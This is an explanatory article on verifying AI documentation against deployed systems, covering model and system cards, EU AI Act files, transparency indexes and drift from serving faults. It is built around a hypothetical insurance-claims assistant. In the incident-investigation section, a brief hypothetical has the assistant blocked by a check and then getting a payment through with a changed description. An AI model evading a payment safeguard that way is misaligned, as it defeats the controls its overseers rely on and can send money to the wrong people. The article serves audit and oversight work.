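# Checking AI system documentation against what is deployed

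## What AI documentation says and what would count as evidence for it

AI system documentation is what organisations write to describe the AI systems they build or use and to set rules for those systems. It ranges from a one-page summary on a download site to reports of several hundred pages. Some of it comes from developers, the firms that train models and build products on them, and some from deployers, such as the banks, hospitals and public offices that use those products. People who must decide something about an AI system, such as whether to buy it or whether it caused an accident, usually start with these documents because they cannot inspect the computers it runs on. Checking the documentation means comparing it with evidence from building and running the system, such as model files, settings, test results and logs.

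Descriptive documentation covers what an AI system is, how it was developed and how it performed. Policy-oriented documentation sets out what a system, or the organisation itself, must, may or must not do. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, a proposal for writing such rules in machine-readable form, similarly classes model cards, data cards and system cards as descriptive, and says that none of them sets binding rules for a deployed system. A description can be false from the day it is written, so a checker tests whether it is accurate. Because a rule is neither true nor false, the checker instead looks at whether people and machines follow it.

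### Documents that describe a system

The most familiar format is the model card, a short document on one model's intended use, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it after researchers had found that commercial face-recognition products made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Those errors surfaced only once the products were in use. The paper, presented at a 2019 conference on fairness and accountability, includes example cards for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

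The model card proposed by Mitchell and colleagues runs to one or two pages. It lists the model's developer, date and version, its intended uses, the uses its makers advise against, the test data, and results for separate groups of people. The version field lets readers match known bugs to the right release, which already helps a little with checking. A datasheet is the equivalent for a dataset and records where the data came from, who labelled it and how. Mitchell and colleagues meant model cards and datasheets to complement each other.

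A system card is a longer document about a released AI system, its tests and its safeguards. The system is the model plus everything around it, including filters, tools, search components and the interface. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) list OpenAI and Anthropic among the publishers of system cards for frontier models, and count 22 cards from Meta on the systems behind Facebook and Instagram. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a newsletter essay by tairc, gives an example of how far a system can differ from a model. OpenAI's GPT-5 card of August 2025 covered a product with a faster model, a reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose among them, but OpenAI's main evaluations covered only some of those models. Firms also use the term "system card" differently, one for a document on the architecture of an application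 and another for a document on a model family and the decision to release it.

The US standards agency NIST has so far drafted voluntary documentation templates only for datasets and models, in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026). The draft defines a model as architecture and parameters alone, so the model template doesn't cover a filter that screens the model's answers. NIST left whole systems to future work because it judged documentation practice at that level less mature.

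Technical documentation is the file that a law requires a provider to keep and show to authorities. In EU law, a provider is the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. These include the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the versions of relevant software, datasheets where relevant, test logs, test reports dated and signed by those responsible, and a description of relevant changes over the system's life. Because the file must include signed test reports, it is closer to evidence than a model card is.

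An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. The idea comes from the software industry, where firms use similar lists to find which of their products contain a faulty component. Sidhpurwala and colleagues have proposed linking these lists to model cards. Even a complete bill of materials may not show how well the system works.

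None of these formats guarantees accurate contents. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between providers' performance claims and results in independent deployments.

### Documents that set rules

In a safety framework, a developer commits to testing for specified dangerous capabilities and to having specified safeguards in place before it releases a model that has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the model. Management-system policies are an organisation's internal rules for running its AI work, with named responsibilities, reviews and approval steps. Many organisations write them to fit ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, or NIST's risk management framework.

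All these rules tend to be far removed from the workings of the systems they govern. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) argues that an organisation can adopt either the ISO standard or the NIST framework and still be unable to identify what the assertions in a given output were based on. To affect how a system works, a policy needs a control, which is a concrete measure, such as an approval step, meant to carry it out.

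Real documents mix the two kinds. A system card usually has a passage on safeguards, and Annex IV calls for human oversight measures alongside accuracy figures. It is therefore more useful to check individual claims than whole documents. A claim is one statement that could be true or false of a particular system at a particular time.

### An insurance assistant and two sentences about it

Suppose an insurer uses an AI assistant to settle small claims, such as those for broken windows and stolen bicycles. The assistant reads the customer's message, looks at the photographs, checks both against the customer's policy, and pays the claim. A software vendor built the assistant, which calls a language model, M, that a third firm trained and runs on its own servers. It is common for the work to be divided this way.

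The vendor's system card contains a descriptive sentence about the assistant: "it runs model M, version 3, which scored 94% on test T". The insurer's internal rules contain a policy sentence: "no payment above €500 is approved without human review". (Insurers have their own uses for the words "claim" and "policy". Here a claim is always a statement in a document, and a policy is a rule for the system or the organisation.)

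### Where the evidence lies

Implementation evidence is material that building or running a system produces. Seven kinds come up again and again.

| Evidence | Contents | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers that make up the model | The model's developer; for an open-weight model, anyone with a copy |
| Configuration | Settings that select the model, its tools, its filters and the approval steps | The vendor or deployer; the developer for settings on its own servers |
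| System prompt | Standing instructions that the application sends to the model ahead of the user's text | Whoever built the application |
| Code commits | Dated changes to the software around the model, with their authors | The vendor's or deployer's engineers |
| Evaluation records | Test questions, the model's answers, scores, settings of the test run | Whoever ran the test, most often the developer |
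| Deployment records | Which version went live, when, and who authorised it | Each firm, for the part it operates |
| Runtime logs | Inputs, outputs, tool calls, approvals and errors during use | Split among the firms, according to whose machines did the work |

In the insurance case, no firm holds all seven. The insurer can look at its own approval settings and payment records, but it may know M only as a name in a contract. The vendor knows which model name its program requests. Only M's developer can look at the weights that produced an answer.

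EU law on logs follows the same division. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Providers must keep those logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them (Article 19, artificialintelligenceact.eu), and deployers have the same duty for logs under their control (European Commission, *Article 26*). If the insurance assistant counted as high-risk, the vendor and the insurer could both meet these duties without having any logs from the developer's servers.

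The kinds of evidence also differ in what they can establish. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a paper on AI systems that act through software tools, distinguishes configuration, which shows what an agent could do, from run records, which show what it did. A settings file with an approval step at €500 is good evidence that someone set up the step, but it doesn't show what payments were made. Zhao also argues that the writer of every record should be named, because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. For example, a bank's ledger is better evidence of what the insurer paid than a log the assistant keeps about itself.

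### Three questions for any claim

Anyone who checks documentation has to determine which system a claim refers to, whether the claim was true of that system, and whether it is still true. The NIST draft has a counterpart for each of these questions.

On reference, the only compulsory field in the draft's basic model template is the identifying descriptors, which must contain enough information to determine whether a given model is the one described. These can include names, version numbers and release dates. They can also include a cryptographic signature of the model file, a code that anyone can check against the file, but the draft leaves this optional. On truth, the draft calls for information that is factual, precise and based on evidence. On currency, it recommends that a document presented as current match the most recent version of the model, and that authors who add information after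 release give the date of their last update.

A claim can pass on one question and fail on another. The 94% may be a correct score for version 3, but the vendor may have moved the assistant to version 4 in May. Or the assistant may still run version 3, but the developer may have measured the 94% on a trial build, then altered the build before release and kept the same name. In both cases every number in the system card is genuine, but the 94% was measured on a different system from the one deployed.

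The questions also apply to rules once they are rewritten as claims. Read as an instruction to staff, the €500 sentence is neither true nor false. To check it, someone has to turn it into a claim about conduct, such as "During March, a person reviewed every payment above €500 before the money left." Zhao's conditions for an auditable claim can guide the rewriting. The claim must specify the following before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule the checker will use to decide. "Our agent is safe" can't be audited because it doesn't specify these things.

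### What would settle the descriptive sentence

The sentence about model M makes two claims and implies a third. One claim is that the assistant runs version 3, which can be checked against the configuration, deployment records and runtime logs. Zhao discusses a similar claim, "The deployed agent is the one we documented", and requires that identifiers in the run records match the versions in force for the model, its tool definitions and controls such as the approval step. A checker with access to the weights could go further and compare their cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, with the hash of the version 3 release.

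The evidence for a claim that version 3 scored 94% on test T would be the evaluation records. They need to include the exact version of T, the prompt format, the model's settings, its answers, the scoring method and the date. Without all of these, a second tester who got 89% could not tell whether the developer had made a mistake or had run a different test.

The sentence attributes the 94% score to M, but it suggests that the assistant itself is about 94% good at something. The developer may have tested M alone, while the vendor added a system prompt, a search through insurance terms and a filter. No record of the developer's test covers that combination. To support the suggestion, someone would have to run T, or a test closer to insurance work, on the assistant as the insurer uses it, and keep the records.

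### What would settle the policy sentence

Here the checker needs the text of the rule that was in force, a complete list of payments above €500 for the period, and a record for each payment showing that a person approved it beforehand. The list should come from the bank or the payment system, because the checker needs to find any payments missing from the assistant's own log. The approval record should contain the reviewer's name, the time, the amount and the recipient. Without the amount and recipient, an approval of one payment could be mistaken for an approval of another.

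Zhao gives a similar example. A firm states that "a person approves every external email", and the agent's chat window logged a confirmation for one email, but the server that issues permissions has no record of a permission for it. The firm's rule required that permission in advance and the server's log was complete, so the email broke the rule despite the confirmation. Whether a click on "OK" in the window of the insurer's assistant counts as human review likewise depends on how the rule defines it. An organisational chart would be even weaker evidence. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, rejects the chart and calls for the named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in, the escalation route and the record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

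Some difficulties come from the wording of the rule, and logs can't resolve them. The rule may not specify whether two payments of €300 for the same broken window count as one payment above €500, or whether approving forty payments in a batch counts as approving each one. Whoever wrote the rule has to decide such cases. Even a perfect record of approvals doesn't show whether the reviewer understood what was on the screen.

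The claim is easier to refute than to confirm. One €800 payment shown to have gone out without review is enough to refute it for March. To confirm it, the checker has to account for every payment that month, and if the approval log for one afternoon is missing, that afternoon's payments stay unresolved.

### Who needs to know what

An auditor wants to know whether a claim held across a whole period, and so needs complete records and a standard agreed in advance. *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, includes a comment from the accounting firm PwC listing what an audit requires. The list covers the organisation's governance structure, the model's configuration, the design of the controls, and the results of tests during development and during the period under audit. For the insurance assistant, the auditor might ask whether the €500 rule held from January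 to December.

An incident investigator starts from one event, say €2,000 that reached a stranger's account on a Tuesday afternoon. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Context matters if, for example, a check blocked the assistant's first attempt and the assistant then succeeded with a changed description. A log of completed payments would not include the blocked attempt. The investigator also needs to know which version of everything was in place that afternoon, which a system card written in spring may not show.

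A regulator asks whether the system meets the law. Under the European Commission's *Article 11* text, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date, and give authorities enough information to assess compliance. The regulator must therefore know whether the documentation describes the product now on sale, and what has changed since the provider first wrote it. A public model card will seldom be enough. Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documents to be less comprehensive than those for regulators, especially where trade secrets or personal data are involved. The EU duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex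 I.

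## Why descriptive claims are hard to check

Most attempts to check a published claim about an AI system stop before anyone finds out whether it is true. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and asked whether an outsider could validate each one using only the information released with it. On a six-field scoring sheet, 21% of the claims were directly verifiable. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to what the developer used in the test.

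A claim that fails such a check may still be true. The developer may have run a careful test and reported it honestly, and an outsider would have no way to find out.

### What stops a checker

The insurance vendor's system card names a model, a version and a score. If it said only "the assistant runs model M", a tester wouldn't know which model to try, because M may exist in several versions and sizes. Real model names are often this loose. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists "Claude 4" and "Llama 4", which are names of model families. If a tester got a poor result from one member of a family, the developer could reply that the claim was about another. Even an exact version number helps only until someone changes the system behind it.

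A sentence such as "M version 3 answers 94% of insurance questions correctly" gives the version but omits the test conditions. The developer might have allowed five attempts at each question and counted it as correct if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 60% chance of success on each independent attempt would then pass about 99% of the time. Documents also tend to omit whether the test questions were in the training data. If they were, a high score may reflect memory. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose and found that none adequately reports this overlap. The companies test their main models extensively but often give too little detail for anyone else to reproduce the tests.

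Some claims are too vague to test. "The assistant treats customers fairly" could mean that it pays out equally often to different groups of customers, that it makes the same number of mistakes for each group, or just that few people complain. An assistant can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the vendor could defend the claim by picking whichever test the assistant passes. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what the benchmark tested, and what evidence links the two. In one of its examples, someone infers a broad capability from results on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, but that capability also requires common sense and adaptability, which the questions don't test.

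Even a precise claim is hard to check if the evidence is private. "M version 3 answered 470 of the 500 questions in test T correctly" is precise, but an outsider can't rescore the test without M's answer to each question, which developers rarely publish. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of claims about compressed models, which are smaller copies that cost less to run. None of the 16 sources eligible for this part of the audit had released question-by-question answers for the tasks its claims were about. Without those answers, a reader can't tell whether a compressed model with the same score as the original also gets the same questions right.

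Developers commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security to justify limiting access, but the same limits make it easier to overstate performance, according to *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026). The reasons can be genuine. For example, if a developer publishes its test questions, later models may train on them. But some developers also withhold basic facts. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three other companies scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

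Finally, the same model can get different scores on the same test. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) notes that outputs may also vary with context, phrasing and earlier conversation, which makes problems harder to reproduce. Suppose that M always gets 440 of the 500 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 60. Its average score is 94%, and about 19 in 20 runs will score between 92.6% and 95.4%. If the developer ran the test ten times and published the best result, the score on the card would typically be about 95.2%. That score would be accurate for one run but would overstate the model's usual performance. A checker who then got 93% could not tell whether anything was wrong, unless the card also gave the number of runs and the spread of their scores.

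### How much support published claims have

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined a larger set of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend). The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. Mahule rated each claim on a three-point scale aligned with the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes AI principles.

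Of the claims, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. The largest group, about 42%, fell in between, so the 38.1% figure depends heavily on where a rater draws the line between partial and good support. Safety claims had weaker support, with only 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

Mahule gives an uncertainty range of 33.5% to 42.8% around the 38.1%, using a bootstrap, which involves redrawing the sample many times to measure how much the result varies. A textbook formula that assumes the 412 claims are independent gives almost the same range, 33.4% to 42.8%. But claims from one document are probably not independent, since a developer who documents one test carefully is likely to document the next one carefully too. The 412 claims come from only 92 documents, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

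The interval also reflects only chance in the draw of claims. It would not show whether the 68 cards came from unusually popular models, or whether a stricter rater would have rated fifty claims one step lower. Hugging Face hosts almost three million models, many with hardly any documentation, and 68 cards can't represent them all unless they are carefully selected. HELM reports differ from developers' own cards because their writers tested other organisations' models, so a figure that pools the two does not describe either group well.

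I would be a mistake, too, to read the scale as a measure of truth.

The study shows that readers of these documents would often have had to take the writer's word for a claim. It does not show whether the claims were true, since an unsubstantiated claim can be true and a well-supported one can be false if the test behind it was faulty. Chaudhury's smaller sample is consistent with the study's finding, with a lower pass rate on a stricter question.

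### What completeness scores measure

Checking whether a document has anything under each expected heading is much easier than checking whether it is accurate. Software can do this for thousands of models, and the results matter because nobody can check a claim that a developer never made. But the software counts an entry as complete even if it is false.

In the largest such measurement, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) started with 2,942,466 public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran a free bill-of-materials generator from OWASP, a software security organisation, on each model. The generator collects information from a model's public files, arranges it in a standard format and scores the result out of 100. Model-card information is worth 30 points, external links 10, and the format's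 required fields, metadata and basic identification 20 each. Each category earns points in proportion to the share of its fields that have an entry, and the generator then deducts a percentage if too many important fields are missing.

The models scored between 46.6 and 68.7, with an average of 54.31. All of them got the full 20 points for required fields, such as a serial number and the name of the format, which describe the bill of materials rather than the model. Results for individual fields varied more.

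| Field | Share of the 97,940 files with an entry |
|---|---|
| Description | 99.99% |
| Description with more than placeholder text | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0.00% |
| Metric | 0.00% |

Almost every file had a description, but only 211 had one with real content. Erfan and colleagues therefore warn users not to treat the existence of a bill of materials as evidence that it is complete. The score is even further from being evidence of truth. If a developer named the wrong training dataset, the generator would award the same credit as for the right one. (Some other generators add cryptographic hashes, which tie the list to particular files.)

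The zeros at the bottom of the table probably come more from the generator than from the models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) analysed 100 Hugging Face model cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them, so it seems unlikely that nearly 98,000 other models have none. More likely, the generator does not copy that information from the cards. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in its extraction may influence which fields appear.

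Developers don't agree on headings, which is part of the difficulty for any such software. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in their material, including 97 for information about usage alone. They then built a scoring system and applied it to 50 models. The system searches the web for public documentation of each item on a list, and three language models vote on whether the coverage is detailed, superficial or absent. The whole exercise cost less than $3. Leading developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Deceptive behaviour was the worst-documented item, on which the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points.

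The text describes 23 items in this scoring, but the published table has 36. The weights also barely reflect how useful each item is for checking. A model's version number is worth 2 points out of 100, so a developer could omit it and still score 98.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose latest edition dates from December 2025, scores companies rather than single documents. Its 100 indicators range from the sources of training data to whether the developer publishes a change log. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest, at 14. xAI ranks near the top in the *Atlas*, however. The *Atlas* gives 45% of its points to safety tests and critical risks, whereas the index also has many indicators on data, computing power and use after release. Newer documents may explain some of the gap, because Mamirov and colleagues reviewed Grok 4.1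 and the index covered Grok 3. Still, a completeness score is hard to interpret without the list of questions it is based on.

The index average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret because the team changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. The team also had to compile the reports for six companies, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. Still, some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that the score measures what a company discloses, not how good its model is. A point for disclosing a figure also does not establish that the figure is right.

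### Convincing files about systems that do not exist

A document can be complete, specific and consistent, and still describe a system that does not exist. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) produced 120 such documents for *AIReg-Bench*. They wanted to test how well language models judge compliance with the EU AI Act, but could find little or no real technical documentation in public, so they had a language model write some.

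The model first wrote overviews of fictional high-risk systems, for uses such as credit scoring and exam supervision. It then planned whether and how each system would breach a particular article of the Act. Finally, it wrote an excerpt of technical documentation to fit the plan, from the viewpoint of a provider trying to demonstrate compliance. Because the systems were fictional, any tests or safety measures described in the excerpts were fictional too.

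Three members of a team of six legal experts (law students, law graduates and lawyers) rated each excerpt. They rated how likely it was to be realistic, consistent and the kind of document a large European company might give its assessor, and the median rating was 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. They also rated how likely the system was to comply with the law, and 111 of these 360 ratings were the highest possible. That is about 31%, close to the one third of excerpts that Marino and colleagues had used prompts to steer towards compliance.

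The experts in this study saw only invented files, so it did not test whether they could tell fakes from real ones. Readers asked to do that might look harder. The experts also disagreed at times. Their compliance ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and one credit-scoring excerpt received one rating of 1 and two of 5. But the study shows that a well-written file is cheap to produce. The team generated the files with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model it chose partly for its price.

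Automated readers don't solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance scores were within one point of the experts' median for 113 of the 120 excerpts. That is impressive agreement about what the texts implied, but neither the model nor the experts could check the texts against a real system, because none existed. Another model, o3 mini, was more lenient than the experts on 54.2% of the excerpts.

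Anyone who judges a system by its file is therefore judging the writing, at least until they check some of the file's claims against outside evidence. In the insurance case, an assessor could pick one test from the file and ask for its evaluation records. A dishonest vendor could invent those records too, but would have more trouble matching them to the insurer's payment data or the model developer's logs.

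### Real features that a checker rejected

Strict checking also rejects true statements. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes an example from a group of AI agents that write documents together. One agent drafts text from source material, and another, the Corroborator, compares the draft with that material and labels it substantiated or fabricated. When the system had to describe how it stores and reuses past work, the Corroborator labelled six drafts in a row as fabricated.

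Waites attributes the rejections to gaps in the documentation. Three rounds of improvements to the documents resolved them without any change to the system's design. This led to a rule that every statement about the design must refer to code, a configuration file or a tool specification. Until then, the Corroborator could not distinguish a feature that existed from one that only sounded likely.

Some drafts, however, did present possible features as real ones. Another described consulting earlier work as routine behaviour, based on a single occasion when a user had told the system to do so. The label "fabricated" covered both these overstatements and real features that lacked a reference, although overstatements need rewriting and unreferenced features only need a pointer to the code. A third label, for claims that the supplied material neither supports nor contradicts, would have made this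 difference clear.

The case itself calls for caution because the system wrote the paper under Waites's direction, so the paper is another description of a system by those responsible for it. Across 733 documents, the Corroborator labelled 52% as fabricated and 48% as substantiated. Waites takes the even split as a sign that it could tell good drafts from bad, but labelling them at random would produce about the same split. To find the error rate, someone would have to check a sample of the verdicts by hand.

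The practical advice does not depend on those figures. Suppose the insurance vendor's card says "the assistant compares each photograph with earlier ones to detect reuse". If the card gives no reference, an auditor with only the card should mark the claim as unsupported rather than false. If it gives the file and the code commit, an engineer with access could probably check the claim in an afternoon.

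### What descriptive documents are good for

Unverified documentation can still help people choose a model. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), who studied the documentation of 240 widely used projects, argue in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* that users with too many options and too little time may rely on superficial signals and dismiss suitable models early. A model card is a quick first filter. If a card states that a model works only in English, an insurer with German customers can rule it out without testing it. Stated weaknesses like this are also easier to believe than stated strengths, because a developer has little reason to invent a weakness.

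A published description also puts the developer on record. Samadi (2026) argues in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* that such documents don't verify safety but are valuable because they make safety claims available to outside readers. Those readers may include courts. The US law firm Cooley warns in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) that if the disclosures required by new state AI laws diverge from a company's securities filings, investor presentations or marketing, the company may be liable under securities, fraud or consumer protection law as well as the AI laws. Outsiders can check for such contradictions without access to the model by comparing what a company told a regulator with what it told its customers. If the two statements contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

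The value of disclosure depends on the rules and their enforcement. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) identifies three weaknesses in laws on training-data disclosure: the required information may not serve the law's stated purpose, authorities may not enforce the requirement, and developers may not change their practices as a result. The enforcement problem is visible in the EU, where providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries and an estimated 20 models without one.

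Liability may also make documents vaguer. A company that publishes "94% on test T, version 3, average of ten runs" gives a future opponent something to disprove, while "strong performance on insurance tasks" is fairly safe. A law that requires disclosure but leaves the wording to the company may therefore produce many vague claims, unless it also requires details such as the version and the test conditions.

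## How a deployed system departs from its description

A precise claim may not describe the product customers use, even if all its evidence is published. One reason is that the score may have been measured on the model alone, as M's 94% was. Another is drift, the growing difference between a document and the system it describes as that system changes. Much drift comes from changes that nobody regards as a new version.

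### The layers of a deployed system

The insurance assistant's answers depend on model M's weights and on at least eight other layers, which several firms control.

| Layer | What can change | Who can change it | Would a card normally record the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | More training, or a replacement model | The model's developer; for open weights, anyone with a copy | Yes, if the developer treats the result as a new version |
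| Numerical precision | How finely the computer rounds its numbers | Whoever runs the model | Rarely |
| Serving software and hardware | Chips, drivers, how servers group requests | Whoever runs the model, and their suppliers | No |
| Routing | Which server or model gets a request | The developer, a cloud platform or the vendor | A system card may mention a router, but not later adjustments |
| Sampling settings | How much chance enters the choice of words | The developer sets defaults; the vendor can often override them | A card may give the settings of a test, but not those of the product |
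| System prompt | Standing instructions to the model | Whoever built the application | A system card may summarise it at release, but seldom later edits |
| Tools | Search, databases, payment functions | The vendor and the tools' suppliers | A system card may list them at release |
| Memory | What the application keeps from earlier exchanges | The vendor, and users simply by using it | Rarely |
| Product defaults | Options that apply unless a user changes them | The vendor; sometimes the deployer | Rarely |

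Documentation covers a system's weights better than its other parts, but an imprecise model name can still hide a change to the weights. In an August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI gave separate results for GPT-5.5 Instant and for that model's May and June updates.

Precision matters because computers round numbers, and after rounding, a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains how this can affect users. Servers process each prompt in a batch with other customers' prompts, and the software may add the numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The same batch can give the same result every time, but customers can't choose their batch. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer continues from that word.

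Estimates of the effect on test scores vary widely. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models in 16-bit arithmetic on varying numbers of graphics processors. The standard deviation of their accuracy on a mathematics test ranged from 0.23 to 2.53 percentage points. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites research in which accuracy moved by double-digit percentages between repeated runs, even with the randomness setting at zero. The paper also lists new chips, drivers and software libraries as causes of change. OpenAI gives customers a code, the system fingerprint, to help them track such changes. If the code changed, the insurance vendor could infer that something on the servers had changed, but not whether the answers had got worse.

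Routing can change a product while every model in it stays the same. The router in GPT-5 picks a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this", according to an OpenAI page reproduced by ConductAtlas. If OpenAI made the router use the faster model more often, users would notice, but the test results for both models would still be correct. Memory is unusual because it can change what a system does through use alone.

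Product defaults can determine who approves an agent's actions. ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* reports that since 14 August 2026, new sessions on three plans of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have started by default in a mode where software screens the agent's actions and the user no longer approves each one. A company manual that said "the developer approves every command" could have become false that day for staff who had never chosen a mode. In the new mode, Claude Code also ignores some very broad permission rules but leaves them in the settings file, so an auditor who read only the file would find rules that were not in force.

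A deployed system can be safer than the one its documentation describes. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the software blocked 89%. If the software replaced human review but the manual still described human review, the manual would be wrong, though the system would probably be safer.

Developers warn readers that cards and products differ. *Scope of testing*, a reposted part of OpenAI's card for its o1 model, warns that performance in production may vary slightly with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt. For the GPT-5.6 update, OpenAI ran its safety tests without system-level safeguards to measure the model's underlying behaviour rather than the complete product's. The main GPT-5.6 card is more helpful on default settings, because OpenAI shows how performance changes with reasoning effort, the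 amount of thinking the model does before it answers. A reader who knows a product's current setting can find the matching result.

Some cards have change logs, but these may record changes to the card rather than to the product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and its log entries for 9 September list clearer explanations of the alignment tests and revisions to a section on how the model reasons about grading.

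A complete log of product changes would be very long. Anthropic's engineers merged more than 3,000 changes to the Claude website and desktop app in two weeks in August, or over 200 a day, according to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026). They also added nearly 200 feature flags, which can turn new code on for some users and off for others, so two customers could have had different versions of the product at the same time. The aim was to make the product faster, and Anthropic reports no customer-facing incident. Most of these changes wouldn't matter to a reader of a system card, but it is hard to know in advance which ones will.

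### Server faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how faults in the serving layers made some Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells access through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 were misrouted to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished on its own platform by 16 September and on Amazon's by 18 September.

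On 25 August Anthropic also deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use Google's TPU chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The last fault involved numerical precision and sampling. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks at random among the likely ones. On the TPUs, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so the steps could identify different words as the most probable, and the most probable word was sometimes dropped. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 they deployed what they thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround, but the workaround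 had been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September after user reports consistent with the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

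Users had begun complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not investigate until late in the month. Its tests had little chance of catching the routing fault at first. Suppose M had the same fault and gave half as many correct answers when requests went to the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests affected, M's 94% on test T would fall by about 0.4 points, well within the 1.4 points by which chance can move the score. With 16% affected, the score would fall by about 7.5 points, but only a test run through the live servers during that hour would show the drop.

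Anthropic gives further reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the tests missed what users noticed. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and when complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive tests, including some that run continuously on production systems.

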